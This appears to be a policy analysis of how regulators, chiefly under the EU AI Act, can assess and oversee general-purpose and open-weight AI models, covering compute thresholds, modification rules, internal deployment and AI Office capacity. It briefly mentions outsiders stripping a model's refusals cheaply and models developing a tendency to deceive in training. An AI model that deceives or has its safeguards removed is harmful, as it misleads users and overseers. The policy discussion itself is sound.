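Monitoring can't reverse harms that are complete by the time anyone notices them, such as a death, the theft of a secret, or the disclosure of instructions for a weapon. This is true of hosted models too, although their developers can at least stop the next case. The developer of an open-weight model may learn exactly how someone caused a disaster and still be unable to stop another person from repeating it with the same weights.

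Records of such harms can still help victims seek compensation, show defenders what to protect, and give the next developer evidence about what a similar model might do. They don't settle who should pay, and Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible when an altered open-weight model causes harm.

A reviewer should therefore give a monitoring plan different weight for different risks. If a model might give poor medical advice in a neglected language, most users will want a correction, and early reports can prevent much of the harm. But the first report may come too late if one person might be able to use the model to cause an epidemic. For that risk, a promise to monitor the model adds almost nothing to the case for publishing its weights.

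## Why is a general-purpose model hard to cover with one dossier?

A dossier describes a model as it was when the developer tested it. Afterwards the developer retrains the model, customers connect it to other software, and other people alter any copies they can download. A regulator therefore has to decide how much a model can change before the old evidence stops applying.

### Which changes reopen the file?

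The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't legally binding, treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and everything the developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A developer that fine-tunes or compresses its model must therefore update the existing dossier rather than start a new one. But an outsider who makes a big enough change becomes the provider of a new model.

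| Change | What follows in the EU |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains or compresses its own model | It updates its documents and risk assessment |
| Further training takes the model past 10^25 operations | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks |
| The facts change substantially after the Commission has accepted that a large model poses no systemic risk | The developer notifies the Commission again and may lose its exemption |
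| An outsider modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original | The outsider becomes a provider and documents the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the outsider also takes on the duties for such models |
| An outsider uses less than a third | Usually nothing |

Under this broad definition, developers don't have to submit a new filing for every small update. But two versions built a year apart on one pre-training run can share a file even if the later one is far more capable. The Code of Practice reduces this problem by requiring developers to finish a new assessment before releasing a changed version.

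The Commission chose a third because it expects a change of that size to alter the systemic risk in ways the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is a good reason to include worst-case modification tests in its dossier. Smaller changes can also add up. If five people in turn each modify an open-weight model using a fifth of the original computing power, together they use as much as the original developer did, but none of them becomes a provider.

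The one-third compute threshold is only an indicator of the underlying condition, which is that a modification significantly changes what the model can do, how general it is or how much systemic risk it poses. Removing a model's refusals arguably meets that condition with very little computing power. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, outsiders become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A rule based on the effect of a change would cover people who publish models without safeguards, but the AI Office would have to test thousands of modified models to apply it.

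### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can approve some changes to medical AI before the manufacturer makes them. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the changes and the methods for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

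Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the updated software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If an updated version finds only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan.

The developer of a hosted model could file a similar plan. The developer might promise to release monthly updates only if they stay below a set score on a hacking test, and to request a full review before letting the model use a new kind of tool. This would be stricter than the EU's rules, which let the developer set its own criteria. But stroke software performs one task, so a single test can reveal most of what matters, whereas a general-purpose model can pass its hacking test while getting better at something nobody thought to measure. The plan would also bind only the developer,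 so for an open-weight model it would cover the official versions but not derivatives.

### Duties on the model, its uses or the company

A dossier can't list every use of a general-purpose model. People may build a tutoring service, a debt-collection system and a tool for fraud on the same weights, and the developer may never hear of any of them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare rules for models with rules for their uses and argue that the law should focus on the companies that develop the most advanced AI.

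Rules on how AI is used can burden a huge number of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect people's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Rules on use also work badly for risks that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive, because users can rarely detect them.

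Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, special duties would apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a company might report at regular intervals on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and report major decisions in between. Nobody would have to define a "new model". The duties could also cover risks that no single model's dossier would reveal. For example, a company might own a very capable model that contains no information about making pathogens and a weaker one that does, and the two could be dangerous together.

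| Who or what the rules target | What they cover well | What they miss | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Abilities and tendencies that arise in training | Poor security, sabotage by staff, and models that are dangerous in combination | They can apply before publication, but most derivatives escape |
| Its uses | Harm in a known setting, such as hiring | Uses that nobody foresaw and flaws that users can't detect | They bind lawful businesses but don't deter many criminals |
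| The company | Security, internal decisions and all its models together | Dangerous models from smaller companies | They can't reach copies that other people hold |

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose later conduct can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug companies, by contrast, usually can't make a medicine more dangerous after shipping it. The bank comparison suits hosted models well. Published weights are more like the shipped medicine because the developer's later conduct hardly affects them, although other people can make them more dangerous.

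Company-based rules can also miss dangerous models, which matters particularly for open weights. A start-up that spends $200 million a year could publish the most dangerous open-weight model in the world without reaching the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the leaders become dangerous, and say they don't have a very good answer.

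Lawmakers can combine the approaches, though this creates more paperwork. In the EU, the model triggers the duties, but some of those duties concern the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer that follows the Code has to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

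### What should trigger the duties?

Most current rules use the computing power that went into training, because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

| Trigger | Where it applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | EU | The Commission generally treats the model as general-purpose |
| More than 10^25 operations | EU | The law presumes systemic risk |
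| More than 10^26 operations | California, and New York from January 2027 | The developer publishes reports, with further duties for large companies |
| A classified score on hacking tests | US federal review | The government invites the developer to take part |
| Spending of more than $1 billion a year | Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustration | Duties apply to the whole company |

The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading ones at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Models like o1-mini also do better with more computing power while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements made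 after training, which can also make a model below a threshold perform like one above it.

Developers and regulators can also disagree about which computation to count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 to generate artificial training data for it. Counting both gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the model stays below the threshold if only the training counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and about models that continue to learn while people use them.

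Low thresholds have the opposite problem of including harmless models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations and another 126 that might have been. The Commission makes exceptions for models with narrow abilities, so a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

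A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what regulators care about, but developers learn about those abilities late, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would reward companies for not looking for them. The EU keeps computing power as the main trigger but lets the Commission designate smaller models as having systemic risk. Designation works for a hosted model, but the extra duties begin only when the Commission notifies the developer. If the developer has already published the weights, the safety report will come too late to affect the release.

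The EU's standard for systemic risk also changes over time, because it depends on whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level of ability. A developer could therefore argue that its open-weight model has fallen too far behind the best hosted models to count as a systemic risk, however dangerous it is. The developer can't cite safeguards, because the Commission doesn't accept them as grounds for an exemption.

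The best available option is probably to screen models by computing power first, then run a short test of dangerous abilities on any model above a low threshold whose weights the developer plans to publish. If such a test cost $20,000, testing all 201 of the models that Epoch AI identified would cost about $4 million. That is little for the industry but a lot for a university laboratory. A short test could also miss abilities that a longer one would reveal.

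### Models that never leave the company

Rules that begin at release don't cover models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls automated AI research one of the most consequential uses of such models. A flawed internal model could write code or training data for a successor whose weights the company might later publish. Internal models can also harm outsiders directly. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, a research model the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

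The AI Act may already apply to some of these models. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide claims could therefore be covered even if it never sold the model.

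Lawyers differ in emphasis on when the EU AI Act covers models used internally. The law firm Weil advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that internal use is generally outside the Act unless one of the Commission's two conditions applies. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, presents four readings of the Act that would cover internal models and tests them against objections, including the Act's exception for scientific research and development. A difficult case is an AI company that uses an internal model to build its next commercial one, because the internal model may be essential to the product but the company can also describe the work as research.

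A clearer rule would require evidence before a company relies on a model for important internal work, such as writing security software or training other models. Reviewers would have more time to find problems before anyone published the weights. But they would be assessing an unfinished model that might change every week, and the company would have to reveal research secrets that could leak. Requiring a full dossier for each experimental version would also slow safety research.

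### Downloads across borders

Once a developer uploads weights to a public site, people in most of the world can download them. The EU AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a developer makes available in the EU in the course of business, including through a download site, wherever the developer is based. If others build a foreign developer's model into products for the EU, the developer can avoid becoming the model's provider by clearly excluding distribution and use there. Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to put this exclusion in their contracts.

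If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider. Responsibility then falls on a company that didn't train the model and may know little about how it was trained. The exclusion also doesn't stop a person in Europe from downloading the weights for private use.

Strict rules could lead developers to release models from other countries. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), Smith, Stanley and colleagues thought large multinational companies were unlikely to abandon the EU market permanently to avoid its rules. That is persuasive for companies with European customers, but a developer that gives its weights away has less income to lose. It could publish them from a country with weaker rules, and Europeans could still download them.

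International agreement would be the most complete answer, but it is slow. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since November's US elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time. Campaigners also want the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Any agreement would leave a gap if even one country with a capable developer stayed out.

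### Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

All these answers give regulators more work. In July 2026, the AI Office's unit for systemic-risk models had 36 people. In May, Lawfare had described the office as significantly underresourced and cited the policy organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These figures may not count exactly the same jobs, but reaching 160 would still require a large expansion. An amendment to the AI Act, which lawmakers were then negotiating, was also due to make the office responsible for more AI systems.

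Suppose a thorough review takes five people three months. A unit of 36 could form seven teams and complete 28 reviews a year if its staff did nothing else. With 160 people, it could complete 128. Under the Code, developers have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so 20 such models would require at least 40 updates a year, not counting new models. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 must also comply by August 2027.

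The office therefore has to trust much of what it receives. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Even whether those duties apply depends on a declaration, since the developer estimates how much computing power it used and describes its method to the Commission.

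Spot checks would take less work than reviewing everything. If the office chose one report in five at random and repeated its most important test, a developer that misreported one result in each of five reports would have about a 67% chance of having at least one of those reports checked. The office also has sources of information that take less work. According to Mätzler, it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers can expose a result that a company hid, but they can't report a danger that nobody tested for.

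### Strengthening society instead

Governments could also spend less effort on judging models and more on preparing for their misuse. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences and call society's resilience the most neglected one. Examples include repairing old software, keeping backups that attackers can't reach, and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

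Resilience avoids many of a dossier's difficulties. A hospital with secure software is better protected whether the attacker uses an official model, a derivative, a stolen copy or no AI at all. Nobody has to decide when a model becomes new or which country's law applies. Investment in resilience is useful even if the feared model never appears. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think massive spending on protecting critical infrastructure would be justified if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they expect defenders to need the most advanced models.

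Resilience takes time, however. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. The same limit applies to defences. A hospital may need years to replace its equipment, while a model's weights can spread within a day. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that attackers face practical obstacles too, but that is more reassuring for attacks that need a large organisation than for those one person can carry out with a downloaded tool.

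The systems that need protection are also changing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the US are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. An electricity company could therefore strengthen its defences against attackers' models while coming to depend on an unreliable model.

Some people would remain exposed even after heavy spending on defences. A private person can do little to stop someone from making a sexual deepfake of them. Poor countries may be unable to afford the defences that rich ones have, although people everywhere can download the same weights. Better vaccines and hospitals could reduce deaths from a new pathogen, but people would die before the response took effect.

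Defenders would also need to know what to prepare for. If tests before release showed that an open-weight model could break into small company networks, as the UK and US institutes found with Kimi K3, the developer could warn the makers of vulnerable software and delay publication while they fixed it. Without that evidence, defenders might first learn what the model can do from an attack.
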